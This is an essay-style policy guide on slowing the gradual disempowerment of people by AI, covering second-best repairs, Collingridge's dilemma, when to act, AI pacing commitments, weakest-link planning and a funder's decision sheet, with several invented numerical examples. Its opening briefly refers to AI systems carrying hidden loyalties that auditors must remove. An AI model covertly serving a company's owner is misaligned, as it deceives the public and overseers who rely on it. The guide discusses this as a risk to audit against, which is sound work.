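Some designs avoid the dilemma. If a company openly refuses certain uses, auditors can remove hidden loyalties and leave the disclosed limits alone, though the Washington ruling on Anthropic makes those limits legally risky for a defense supplier. The same auditors could examine the versions that governments use and report to the legislature and the courts as well as to ministers. Hadshar also sees hope in the small amounts of power that many people still have, particularly if AI makes it easier for a majority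 to coordinate. A measure that gives power to thousands of people, such as a right for any claimant to demand a human decision, creates no single new power holder who needs watching.

Economists have a general account of why repairs can backfire like this. In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for efficiency, meeting one more of the others may not help. The textbook example is a monopoly that pollutes. A monopolist produces less than competing firms would, to keep prices high, so breaking it up lowers prices but increases pollution. If the government can't control the pollution, people could be better off with the monopoly.

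An ideal system would have neither secret loyalties nor a government that ignores its courts. Under the theory, a planner has to judge each repair with the other defects still in place. That doesn't mean planners should tolerate secret loyalties, which could serve a company's owner as easily as the public.

Courts can also strike down part of a reform and leave the rest in force. In 1974 Congress limited both what people could give to federal campaigns and what campaigns could spend. Two years later the Supreme Court struck down the spending limits but kept the limits on giving, a combination Congress had not chosen. Candidates could now spend without limit but collect only small sums from each donor, which Issacharoff and Karlan compare to sending a starving man to a buffet with a thimble-sized spoon. One congressman said fundraising took 80% of his time. A planner should therefore ask how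 a measure would work if a court struck down part of it.

### Six questions to ask before closing a channel

A planner can look for rerouting before a rule takes effect. Suppose a state wants to require that an official decide every disability claim:

| Question | Answer for the disability rule |
|---|---|
| Who loses? | The agency, which saves money with the software, and the company that sells it |
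| What else can they use? | Officials who sign without reading, a contractor outside the rule, or a federal law that overrides the state's |
| How fast? | Signing without reading can start on the first day, hiring a contractor may take a year, and a federal law may take several |
| Who gains power? | The contractor, or Congress |
| What sign would show it? | Decisions that take seconds, officials who almost never overrule the software, or growing payments to contractors |
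| Must two channels close together? | Yes, since the rule should cover contractors from the start |

The first two questions depend on knowing the people affected, so the planner should ask some of them. A claims manager who has worked under three sets of rules can probably describe the next workaround in five minutes. The speed matters because the legislature may need years to pass an amendment.

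Closing two channels together makes sense when the second is already open and pressure can move into it quickly and easily. *Learning soft interventions in complex equilibrium systems* (Besserve and Schölkopf, 2021) uses a simple example from energy policy to show why feedback makes interventions hard to predict. More efficient production uses less energy per item, but it also makes the items cheaper, so people buy more and some or all of the saving disappears. A government can prevent this by taxing energy at the same time to keep the price of the items from falling.

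A similar rebound could follow from good AI audits. If they convince a welfare agency that its software is reliable, the agency may let it decide far more claims. People would then lose influence because of a measure meant to protect them. To prevent this, the legislature could set a minimum number of caseworkers in the law that requires the audits. Besserve and Schölkopf also give a way to compute the best combination of changes, but it too needs a complete model of the system.

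It isn't always worth closing the second channel. Most corporate soft-money donors didn't give to 527 groups, although the law allowed it. Each barrier uses up political support and may restrict people who did nothing wrong, such as a small charity that helps claimants fill in forms but would now count as a contractor. If the second channel is slow or unattractive, the planner can leave it open and monitor it.

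To see whether the rule moves software decisions elsewhere, the state should record, for at least a year before the rule takes effect, how many claims officials, software and contractors each decide. It should also find a similar state without the rule for comparison, and decide beforehand how much displacement it will accept. Suppose the rule takes 10,000 claims a year away from the agency's software. If contractors then use software to decide 2,000 more claims than expected from the comparison state, the rule is still mostly working. If they decide 9,000 more, the legislature should extend the rule to contractors or drop it, because the agency is paying for a second set of managers and claimants have gained almost nothing.

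## Choose when to act

A state that spends a year recording who decides disability claims will learn where pressure is likely to move once it restricts software. But the agency may dismiss most of its caseworkers during that year, leaving too few to carry out a rule that officials must decide every claim. So the planner has to weigh the value of what the state would learn against the harm the delay could do.

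### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's development, people could easily change its course, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control "has become costly and slow". In 1905, for example, a town could easily have kept cars off most of its streets, but few people foresaw what cars would do to it. By 1965 the traffic and smog were obvious, but by then much of the town lived too far out to walk to work. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that an early technology is still changing, and its effects become visible only once people have built it into products and routines.

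Collingridge didn't expect better forecasts to solve this. He wanted people to make choices they could correct later. In 2018 Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, reviewed his advice, which for a welfare agency buying AI would mean something like this:

- Keep the control cost low. This is the cost of putting a mistaken decision right. The agency could rent software by the month instead of paying for a system of its own.
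- Stay flexible. It could use two suppliers and keep a team of caseworkers, so that it never depends on one option.
- Tolerate error. It should prefer uses where people find mistakes quickly and a mistake costs little. Software that sorts incoming letters passes this test. Software that stops payments doesn't, because a claimant may lose their home before anyone notices the error.

Collingridge distrusted projects that take years to build, come in very large units, need a lot of capital and depend on specialized infrastructure. His cases included nuclear power, high-rise housing and the US space shuttle. A single national AI system that handled every benefit would probably have all four features.

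He also described a "hedging circle" in energy policy. Planners assume that demand will grow and build extra power stations just in case. Consumers then use the extra power, which seems to prove the planners right. Similarly, a welfare agency that expects AI to decide claims soon could end its training program. Three years later, it would have too few caseworkers to manage without AI, and its forecast would look accurate.

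Genus and Stirling think that people often cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with the rest of his work. They also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could influence decisions when others have far more power. His preference for small, correctable steps also fits badly with problems that need broad and urgent change, such as climate change. Many small steps can add up to a large change, but they concede that the tension remains. They conclude that the most responsible way to govern innovation is "by democracy itself". A planner worried about disempowerment can't simply rely on democracy, because it is one of the things people may be losing.

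### Waiting while the power to correct shrinks

In the ordinary dilemma, the problem gets harder but the people who have to solve it stay about as capable as before. American refiners began adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s, and the government began phasing it out in the 1970s. The delay did great harm, but the lead had not taken any power away from Congress, the courts or voters.

As gradual disempowerment proceeds, the people who would correct it lose the means to do so. Unions lose the ability to threaten a strike, legislators lose their expert staff, and agencies lose the employees who could take work back from the software. Waiting may not even provide much information, since an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers has also dismissed the people most likely to notice bad decisions.

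Losses can compound while the planner waits. If they grow by 10% a period, as in the earlier two-variable example, they double in about seven periods. The best measure in that example lowered the growth factor to 0.96, at which losses take 17 periods to halve. So if the planner waits seven periods before adopting it, losses take another 17 periods to return to where they were when the wait began.

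Even this assumes that the same measure will work as well later, which may be false if the system shows hysteresis. In a system with hysteresis, the point at which a change happens depends on the direction the system is moving in, so undoing a change takes more than preventing it would have. Krueger, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations*, trace the term to magnetized iron. Switching off the field that magnetized the iron doesn't return it to its original state, which requires a field in the opposite direction.

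Ecologists documented hysteresis in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands. Phosphorus pollution clouded the water around 1970, and the plants on the lake bed died for lack of light. Without plants to hold the sediment, the water stayed cloudy. The plants returned only in the 1990s, after phosphorus had fallen well below the level at which they had disappeared.

Organizations can lose skills in a similar way. Britain began the last of its Vanguard nuclear submarines in 1993 and did not start building the next class, the Astute, until 2001. During the gap, the shipyard lost many of its designers and skilled workers. The first Astute submarine entered service in 2010, several years late, after the builder brought in help from an American submarine maker. The gap was not the only cause of the delay. Still, keeping a small team busy would probably have cost much less than rebuilding one.

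Not every change works like this. Krueger and colleagues warn that people often assume a change is abrupt and irreversible just because it is called a tipping point, and they note that ice can melt back into water. So a planner can wait to defend the level of a payment, which is easy to restore, but should act earlier to protect courts and trained workforces, even if the losses there are no larger at first.

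### When waiting pays

An invented example shows how to weigh the risk of choosing the wrong measure against the loss from waiting. A planner has two measures, only one of which would have any effect, and thinks the likelier one has a 60% chance of being right. The right measure has an effect of 100 if it starts now. A year of study would reveal which one is right, but by then it would have only 70% of that effect, or 50% if the losses are harder to undo.

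| Choice | Average effect if 70% is left after a year | Average effect if 50% is left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Act now on the best guess | 60 | 60 |
| Study for a year, then act | 70 | 50 |
| Take a small reversible step, study for a year, then act | 80 | 70 |

Without the small step, the planner should wait in the first case and act in the second. In general, waiting is better when the share of the effect that would still remain after waiting exceeds the chance that the guess is right.

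The small step could be a law that forbids the agency to dismiss caseworkers for one year. Suppose it halves what is lost by waiting and costs 5 points, mostly in salaries. In the first case the planner keeps 85 points instead of 70, or 80 after the cost. In the second the planner keeps 75 instead of 50, or 70 after the cost. The step is worth taking in both cases if it costs less than 15 points, and the legislature can let the law lapse if the study shows that nobody needed it.

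The example makes waiting look better than it should because it assumes that the study always finds the answer and that the planner can still act on it. If the study has an even chance of settling the question, and the planner otherwise falls back on the 60% guess, waiting is worth 56 in the first case instead of 70. Waiting is also worth 56 if the study always succeeds but there is a one in five chance that the legislature can no longer pass the measure a year later. Either change makes acting now the better choice, unless the planner can take the small step.

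Some supposedly reversible steps are hard to reverse. Firms that received a temporary subsidy for keeping human clerks, for example, would lobby to renew it. A planner should therefore check who would gain from making a step permanent.

### What to do early and what to leave

When to act also depends on the kind of work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when people should work on dangers that might be decades away. He called his first reason for delay nearsightedness. The further off a problem is, the harder it is to see its form, so early work may address the wrong thing. For example, someone who spends 2026 drafting a detailed tax on AI services could find that, by the time a legislature is ready to pass it, most of the income has moved to the owners of chips.

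Ord set four considerations against this:

- Changing direction does more good the earlier it happens, so people should work out early whether they are heading the wrong way.
- Skills and influence last, so people who acquire them early can use them for longer.
- Early work can bring in more workers. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting could plausibly produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Some work has to proceed in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, and hiring more people at the end won't make up for a late start. Ord was least sure about this one.

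He thought it quite plausible that specific research done too soon could have less than a tenth of its later value, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times more early on than later. These figures are guesses, but they suggest that a planner can fund general capacity now and leave details such as tax rates for later. Lawyers who know how to challenge automated decisions, a technical office in parliament, and a union with active members will help whichever link turns out to be decisive.

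When Ord wrote, a survey of experts put the median date for roughly human-level AI at 2040. In a July 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he still thinks AI that matches people generally could easily be more than a decade away. But people can lose influence well before then. Software that decides benefit claims already exists, so planners can see the form of that problem clearly enough to work on it directly.

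Some researchers on AI strategy give a newer reason to postpone work. If AI systems will soon do a hundred times as much research as people can do today, most answers found now will add little, and people should concentrate on decisions that have to be made before then. On this view, people can wait to settle how they should share a legal system with superintelligent AI, but they need to find out now which checks on government depend on human officials, because people have to repair those checks before they fail.

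The help may not come in time, though. If there is a 50% chance that it will arrive and make today's work worthless, the work still has half its value on average. The chance would have to be 90% to reduce the value to a tenth. So the prospect of help is a reason to shift some effort away from questions that can wait, but a weak reason to drop them.

The argument for waiting is even weaker for protections that need more than research. An excellent plan written by AI in 2030 could not produce caseworkers with ten years of experience if nobody had hired them earlier, and it might not persuade a legislature that had stopped listening to voters.

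### Promises that take effect later

A commitment that takes effect at a set threshold could resolve the dilemma. People agree on it before it requires anything of them and before anyone knows who will lose by it, and they act only when the evidence arrives. For example, a law could double the budget of the appeals office in any year when software decides more than 30% of disability claims. However, two commitments on AI changed in 2026 before they had much effect.

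When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it removed its pledge to pause development of more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. Semafor's "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development" (February 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Keeping such a pledge sets a company back most when its rivals are close, which is also when it is most likely to reach a dangerous threshold in a hurry.

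The European Union's AI Act set dates instead of capability thresholds. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits, include human oversight. Most were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amending law came into force six days earlier and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Supporters of the delay argued that companies needed technical standards that weren't ready.

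Anthropic's managers could withdraw their promise by rewriting a document. To delay the duties in its law, the EU needed a public vote in its parliament and the agreement of its member governments, and the duties still have set dates for taking effect. So the law was the stronger commitment, but the people it was meant to protect have to wait at least 16 months longer.

Other automatic commitments last much better. When more people lose their jobs, unemployment insurance pays out more without a new vote, and millions of recipients would notice if it didn't. A promise of protection against disempowerment is more likely to survive if it copies some of these features. The action should be modest, like the appeals budget, because a small spending increase is easier for a government to carry out than a complete halt. An independent statistics office should do the counting, since the ministry could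 keep its official figure at 29% by having caseworkers sign what the software recommends. Claimants should be able to sue if the money doesn't arrive. The state should also train the extra appeals officers before the threshold comes close, or it will have the same excuse for delay that the EU had.

### Slowing AI development

Continued progress toward cheaper and more capable AI drives most of the loops that weaken people's influence, so slowing that progress would act on all of those loops at once. Like the small reversible step in the example, it would preserve more of every measure's effect for planners who need time. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI systems above a specified level of capability.

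In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not ask for a pause. They made the request because those tools don't exist yet and no company or country wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain if all held back but each does better by not holding back.

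In a September essay, Amodei called for an AI slowdown. Within days, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

In November Pachocki proposed a way to measure the pace. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, leading companies would agree on a limit for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, and would not train models to score below it until they could monitor them well enough. The article gives OpenAI's scores as 0.91 for GPT-4 and under 0.8 for its newest models. Perplexity in the usual sense can't fall below 1, so these figures must use another scale. Pachocki did not propose an initial limit, and no company is bound by one. He concedes that better reasoning techniques can make a system more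 capable without changing its score. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, links the timing to industry alarm at a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and at a report on AI speeding up AI research.

On November 30, Amodei published a follow-up to his September essay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the delay was meant to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No safety incident had prompted it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more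 than a few months apart.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. Amodei also wants federal law to require risk assessments before each training run, independent evaluators inside the companies, and a regulator that can ban a dangerous model. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far AI may surpass people.

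People outside the company can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. Anthropic disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October, before its shares were listed. False statements in such a filing carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that the company probably did postpone something. Meanwhile, Anthropic released two new models on November 9. The blogger thezvi's deeper objection, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic is still racing toward superintelligence and so encourages its rivals to race too.

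The most common objection to slowing down is that China would overtake the United States. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies held each new model back for six more months, Chinese companies would also get to copy it about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. If this is right, the United States could start slowing down without a treaty. The estimates are uncertain, and they would matter less if Chinese companies found a way to make progress that didn't depend on American work.

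A planner concerned with disempowerment has a different reason for caution, because slowing the training of new models does not slow the use of existing ones. An agency can keep replacing caseworkers with software it has already bought. Existing systems may be good enough for this to go on for years, so the loops would weaken but continue.

Six weeks is also very little time for institutions. If losses were growing by 10% a year, even a six-week pause that stopped their growth would prevent an increase of only about 1%. A tax law that takes two years to pass would need a slowdown many times longer.

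A regulator that can ban models would also be powerful. At present, the administration that tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on mass surveillance would appoint the people who decide which models may be released. So Amodei's independent evaluators, like the auditors who look for secret loyalties, should not report only to the regulator.

Few planners can slow AI development themselves, and a city council or a small foundation shouldn't count on anyone else doing it. They can prepare measures that a legislature could pass quickly if a slowdown came, and ask what conditions would end it. The companies' conditions for ending a slowdown concern security, alignment and monitoring, and none requires that people still be able to do without the systems. Legislators writing a pause into law could add that requirement. For example, the law could say that before the pause ends, every benefits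 agency must show it can process claims by hand for 90 days.

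## Combine the choices and check that they work

A plan depends on whether its protections are substitutes, any one of which is enough, or complements, which work only together. For example, a rule that benefits agencies must stay able to process claims by hand helps claimants only if someone can make an agency use that ability. A court or a newly elected government could order it, or the staff could refuse to work with the software. If any one of these would be enough, a planner can put the whole budget into the most promising one. But a court may have to give the order, ministers obey it and trained staff carry it out, and then a failure at one step wastes the work on the other two.

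### One protection or all of them

The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed the weakest-link and best-shot cases in 1983. Varian explains them with a walled city in *System Reliability and Free Riding*. In the weakest-link case, attackers can climb over the wall at its lowest point, so the city is only as safe as that point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest matters, so the city is as safe as that wall.

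In an invented example, elections and courts each have a 0.9 chance of holding for the next twenty years, and economic stakes have a 0.3 chance. Each holds or fails independently of the others, and a planner can raise one of the three chances by 0.1.

| What people need | Chance of success now | After adding 0.1 to the weakest | After adding 0.1 to a strong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three to hold | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
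| Any two to hold | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Any one to hold | 0.993 | 0.994 | 1 |

If people need all three protections, the chance that they all hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 24%, and the planner should work on the weakest. If any one is enough, people lose only when all three fail, which has a 0.7% chance. Making a strong protection certain would remove that risk, but the gain is so small that the money would probably do more good elsewhere. If people need two of the three, strengthening a strong one is also better than strengthening the weakest.

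The bottom row assumes that the protections fail for unrelated reasons, which Kulveit and colleagues would dispute. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes cheap enough to defeat all three protections together, and the table applies otherwise. The chance that at least one survives then falls from 0.993 to 0.79. Making a strong protection certain to hold in the other 80% of cases would raise it only to 0.80, while halving the shared risk would raise it to 0.89. For example, if parliament and the courts both check ministries with AI from the same supplier, having one of them switch to a second supplier may do more good than improving either system.

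When all three protections have to hold, a ruler who wants to be rid of them can attack whichever is easiest to break. Varian's model suggests that the defender should also consider how hard it is to attack. If attacking is hard relative to what the attacker would gain, and defending is easier relative to what the defender would gain, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to keep him away. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything possible and still faces attack.

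Partners also behave differently in the two cases. Where only the best effort counts, Varian expects the actor with the most to gain relative to cost to do all the work while the others rely on it. Where the lowest effort counts, nobody gains by doing more than the least willing participant. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions in lab experiments and found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. A foundation that offers to build the country's one good monitoring tool may therefore find that other funders drop out. If a fair election needs an honest count in every region, the foundation can help the region with the weakest election office and expect the others to keep up their own work.

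### How to tell which case applies

Viktor Orbán's party governed Hungary for sixteen years and reshaped the courts and much of the media, but it still lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's new Tisza party, which won 71% of the seats in parliament. This seems at first to show that elections can replace all other safeguards.

But Tisza had help from another protection that had partly survived. Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, names corruption as a main reason Orbán's party lost support, and credits independent media and civic groups with working relentlessly to expose it. Removing a government is easier than repairing what it did. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, cites research finding that 90% of the democracies that turned around after autocratic capture in the last thirty years began to decline again within five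 years. So an election and some free reporting may be enough to remove a ruler, but keeping the gain also takes working courts and officials.

Other cases also suggest that interventions complement each other. Laebens and Lührmann (2021), in *What halts democratic erosion?*, studied Benin, Ecuador and South Korea, where democracy declined substantially but did not break down. The decline stopped when term limits or independent judges, together with economic trouble or anger about corruption, put leaders under pressure. In each case, civil society pushed at the same time as courts, legislatures, voters or rival politicians. But democracy survived in all three countries, and some countries where it broke down may have had the same combination.

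Wealth doesn't seem to substitute for courts in protecting democracy. In *How democracies prevail* (2021), Boese, Edgell and colleagues studied democracies from 1900 to 2019. Strong judicial limits on the executive were associated with a lower risk that a democratic decline would begin and a better chance of surviving one that had. Economic development was associated only with a lower risk that a decline would begin. These findings are correlations, and national wealth isn't the same as people's economic stakes, but they are a reason not to count on rich citizens to stop a decline already under way.

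Some funders have chosen interventions that are meant to reinforce each other. The MacArthur Foundation based the early years of its anti-corruption program in Nigeria on a "sandwich" theory, in which citizens demand change from below while officials enforce rules from above. According to the foundation's *Planting Seeds of Accountability*, it later moved to a broader approach that put more money into states and local areas, and then began to see more signs of progress. This fits the idea that pressure from two sides was not enough, but the progress may also have come from the years of earlier work that the later grants could build on.

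A planner can test more directly, in a small trial, whether two interventions work better together. For example, one group of towns could get a legal clinic for benefit claimants, a second could get a public register of the software that decides claims, a third could get both, and a fourth neither. Suppose 10% of rejected claimants win a reversal with neither, 12% with the clinic, 11% with the register and 25% with both. The clinic and the register are then complements, and funding only one achieves little. If the figures are instead 10%, 20%, 20% and 21%, the two are substitutes, and the planner should pay for the cheaper one. If there is no time for a trial, the planner can follow a few real appeals from start to finish and note who had to act at each step.

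### Who can reach which link

The decisive link may lie beyond a particular actor's reach.

| Actor | What it can change | What it can't change alone | A choice that may suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Taxes, court powers, rules for every supplier | The price of AI, or other countries' laws | A right to a human decision, passed while there is a majority for it |
| Foundation | Which groups, tools and trials survive | Laws | Legal clinics, monitoring, comparison studies |
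| AI company employee | Product design, internal rules, political gifts | Wages or ownership outside the company | A published limit, with outside audits that continue after the employee leaves |
| Union | How an employer introduces AI | Firms where it has no members | A contract clause, won while a strike still hurts |
| Small country | Its own agencies, courts and purchasing | How fast AI develops | Trained caseworkers, shares in foreign AI companies, joint purchasing with neighbors |

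*The Digital Gorilla* (2026), a paper on the balance of power between people, states, companies and AI, gives unions a more detailed list, suggesting bargaining rights that cover management by algorithm, workers' access to their own performance data, and disclosure of how software sets wages and schedules. A union can win some of these from one employer, and legislators can later copy what worked. Employees of AI companies may also have influence out of proportion to their numbers, as in the OpenAI revolt over political gifts.

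Reach can reverse a ranking, as in this invented example. Suppose that full success on link A would lower the growth factor by 0.10, and full success on link B by only 0.03. A foundation's budget covers 1% of what A needs and 20% of what B needs. If partial work brings a proportional share of the benefit, the foundation would lower the growth factor by 0.001 through A and by 0.006 through B, so it should choose B. A government that could pay for either in full should choose A. The foundation's choice depends on benefits being proportional, and they may not be, since a campaign that falls two votes short of passing a bill may achieve nothing.

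The value of funding a link also depends on how much others already spend on it. If each doubling of the money spent on a link does the same amount of good, $2 million does about 35 times as much good on a link that now receives $2 million as on one that receives $100 million. But a link may receive little money because people tried it and made no progress, so the planner should ask former funders why they stopped.

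Whether other people's neglect makes a project more or less valuable also depends on how the protections combine. In the earlier example, if all three protections have to hold, adding 0.1 to economic stakes raises the chance of success by 8 percentage points. If others let the courts slip from 0.9 to 0.5, the same work adds only 4.5 points, because it makes no difference if the courts fail. If any one protection is enough, the same neglect makes that work five times as valuable, though it still adds only half a point.

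People who give advice about systems often recommend working everywhere at once. Deep Transitions, a research group that studies changes in systems such as energy and transport, says interventions should be system-wide and act at several levels, and the Center for Humane Technology gives similar advice. This makes sense for a whole society, and a foundation with four employees can contribute by finding out what others are doing and taking on the part they can't.

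### A decision sheet for one funder

An invented foundation has $5 million to spend over five years in the invented country with strong courts and millions of exposed office workers. It is choosing among a campaign for a citizens' wealth fund, AI support for courts and legislatures, and public tracking of AI use in government.

In the sheet, 100 points is the effect of lowering the growth factor from 1.10 to 1.00, which stops losses from growing. The expected effect is the added chance of success times the effect of success. Every estimate assumes the project gets the whole budget.

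| | Wealth fund campaign | AI for courts and legislatures | Tracking of government AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Lost wages to lost income and bargaining power | Ministries' use of AI to weaker oversight | Automated decisions to citizens' ignorance of them |
| Who has to agree | Parliament | Court administrators and committee chairs | Ministries, or a court that orders disclosure |
| Chance of success that the money adds | 1 to 5 percentage points | 20 to 50 | 40 to 70 |
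| Effect if it succeeds | 20 to 60 points | 2 to 8 | 0.5 to 5 |
| Expected effect | 0.2 to 3 points | 0.4 to 4 | 0.2 to 3.5 |
| Who else works on it | Unions and two parties, against AI companies | Almost nobody | One university team |
| Where pressure may go | Profits move abroad | Ministries rely on informal guidance | Agencies call the software "decision support" |
| Who could end it | A new majority | Whoever sets the courts' budget | A minister who stops publishing |

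If the foundation used the middle of each range, the projects would score 1.2, 1.75 and 1.5, and AI support would seem best. But the ranges make this ranking much less certain than the scores suggest. The foundation should find out whether claimants, reporters or judges would use the tracking information, because that uncertainty is the main reason the estimated effect of tracking varies tenfold. A pilot in two cities could answer this for perhaps $1 million.

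The campaign has by far the largest effect if it succeeds, and ownership probably should come first for this country as a whole, as in the earlier comparison of voice and stakes. But $5 million barely changes the chance that parliament acts. The law may also restrict what the foundation can pay for. The Hewlett Foundation's *What an independent evaluation tells us about strengthening the Congressional budget process* mentions the legal limits on US private foundations that help policy ideas gain traction. If a larger donor had already raised most of the campaign's budget, and the last $5 million would add 10 to 15 percentage points to the chance that parliament acts, the expected effect would be 2 to 9 points and the foundation should switch to the campaign.

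Tracking and court support probably work better together. Claimants can learn from a register that software rejected them, and a judge with the right tools can then find out why. So the foundation could spend $3.5 million on tools for the benefits tribunals and one parliamentary committee, leaving out the other courts so that neither project is left unfinished. It could spend $1 million on the tracking pilot and keep $500,000 in reserve. If the pilot showed that nobody used the register, the foundation would have lost a fifth of its money and could spend the rest where it does more good.

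### Learning from slow results

Comparing losses before and after a project can make a success look like a failure. If a project cuts the growth in losses from 10% a year to 5%, losses will still be 28% higher after five years. Without the project they would have been 61% higher, but the evaluator can't see that without a similar place that didn't have the project to compare against.

The MacArthur Foundation's work in Nigeria shows the problem. The foundation made 340 grants there worth $154.1 million over ten years. In *Big Bet On Nigeria 2.0*, Moses, Rumbold and colleagues (2025) evaluated the second half of that period using 15 case studies, hundreds of documents, a network analysis of the organizations, and a structured survey of experts. They scored progress since 2020 against written standards and concluded that the program had largely met expectations. All 36 states now have laws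 to modernize criminal justice. Transparency and participation improved modestly, accountability held steady, and the gains were fragile.

The evaluators consider it notable that accountability held steady through a pandemic, inflation and political turmoil, and they may be right. The MacArthur Foundation goes further, saying the program helped prevent backsliding. The evaluators list no method that compares similar places with and without the grants, so it is hard to know what would have happened without them. They also wrote the scoring standards with the foundation. The foundation could have had a comparison at little extra cost by starting some of its local work in a randomly chosen half of the states.

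Another difficulty is that the goal can change, as in the Hewlett Foundation's work on American democracy. In 2014 the foundation began a three-year, $50 million trial phase to help Congress deliberate and compromise. Because nobody fully understood how the parts of the system affected one another, the foundation chose to assess the work continuously rather than once at the end. It also used a map of the system to check whether its grants targeted things that could change and whether they might cause harm elsewhere, according to Kumu's *The Madison Initiative*.

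The Hewlett Foundation's *Update on the Madison Initiative in the Wake of the 2016 Election* (2017) describes how the staff narrowed a long list of hypotheses to three areas and asked the board for $20 million a year to continue. Before the board met, Donald Trump won the presidency, which the staff had considered a remote possibility. They later conceded that their goal sounded like "thin gruel" when liberal democracy itself was under strain. The foundation's *Reflections on the first eight years of our U.S. democracy grantmaking* counts four major changes of strategy and reports growing doubts about stand-alone technical reforms.

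Those changes look like honest learning, and a funder that had stuck to the 2014 plan would probably have done worse. But a program that keeps revising its goal can never clearly fail. *Assessing Philanthropy's Role in Policy Change* (Martin, 2021), a literature review, recommends defining success according to the context in which each advocacy group works. That is fair to groups that lose because of an election, as long as the funder writes down the definition before the result is known. When a funder changes its goal, it should also record what happened to the old one.

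Suppose the invented foundation wants to test its tribunal tools in a country with 24 benefits tribunals. It could choose 12 by lottery to get the tools first, then give the tools to the other 12 two years later if they work. The main measure is the share of appeals that claimants win, now 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 26%, the foundation needs about 770 appeals in each group, and more if the tribunals differ a lot. A panel of retired judges could decide a sample of the cases again to check that the tools improve decisions and don't just lead to more reversals.

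The foundation should also state in advance some intermediate signs that would probably appear by a set date if the project were working. Suppose it thinks the tools have a 40% chance of working. If they work, there is an 80% chance that judges will regularly cite the tools' findings by the end of the second year. If the tools don't work, the chance is 20%. If judges aren't regularly citing the findings by then, the chance that the tools work falls to 14%, which is a good reason to stop.

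A change in the agency's own rules would be a more important result, but it happens too slowly to be a good early sign of whether the project works. If it appears within two years in 30% of projects that work and 20% of those that don't, its absence after two years lowers the chance that the project works only from 40% to 37%, which gives a funder little reason to cancel it.

Some results look good before they are secure. A donor who declared victory in Hungary in May 2026 and left would be leaving at the start of the most dangerous years. Boese and colleagues describe Mali, which survived an electoral crisis in 1997 and was seen as a model democracy until soldiers seized power in 2012. The invented foundation should therefore pay someone to count appeals for at least five years after its grants end.

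Stopping can do harm too. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that an antipoverty program of the Northwest Area Foundation, an American funder, fell well short of its goals and disrupted the communities it was meant to help. Residents protested, and the foundation had to take steps to repair the damage. People rearrange their work around a large grant, so a sudden change in the funder's plans can leave them worse off than if they had never received the grant.

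The invented foundation could set these conditions before it spends anything:

- It stops buying tools if judges use them in fewer than a quarter of eligible cases by the end of the second year.
- It stops at once if appeals take half again as long in the tribunals with the tools, or if claimants' medical records leak.
- Someone outside the foundation decides whether either condition has been met, because the staff who chose the project will want one more year.
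- The $500,000 reserve pays to finish open appeals and to give tribunals six months' notice before the tools go away.
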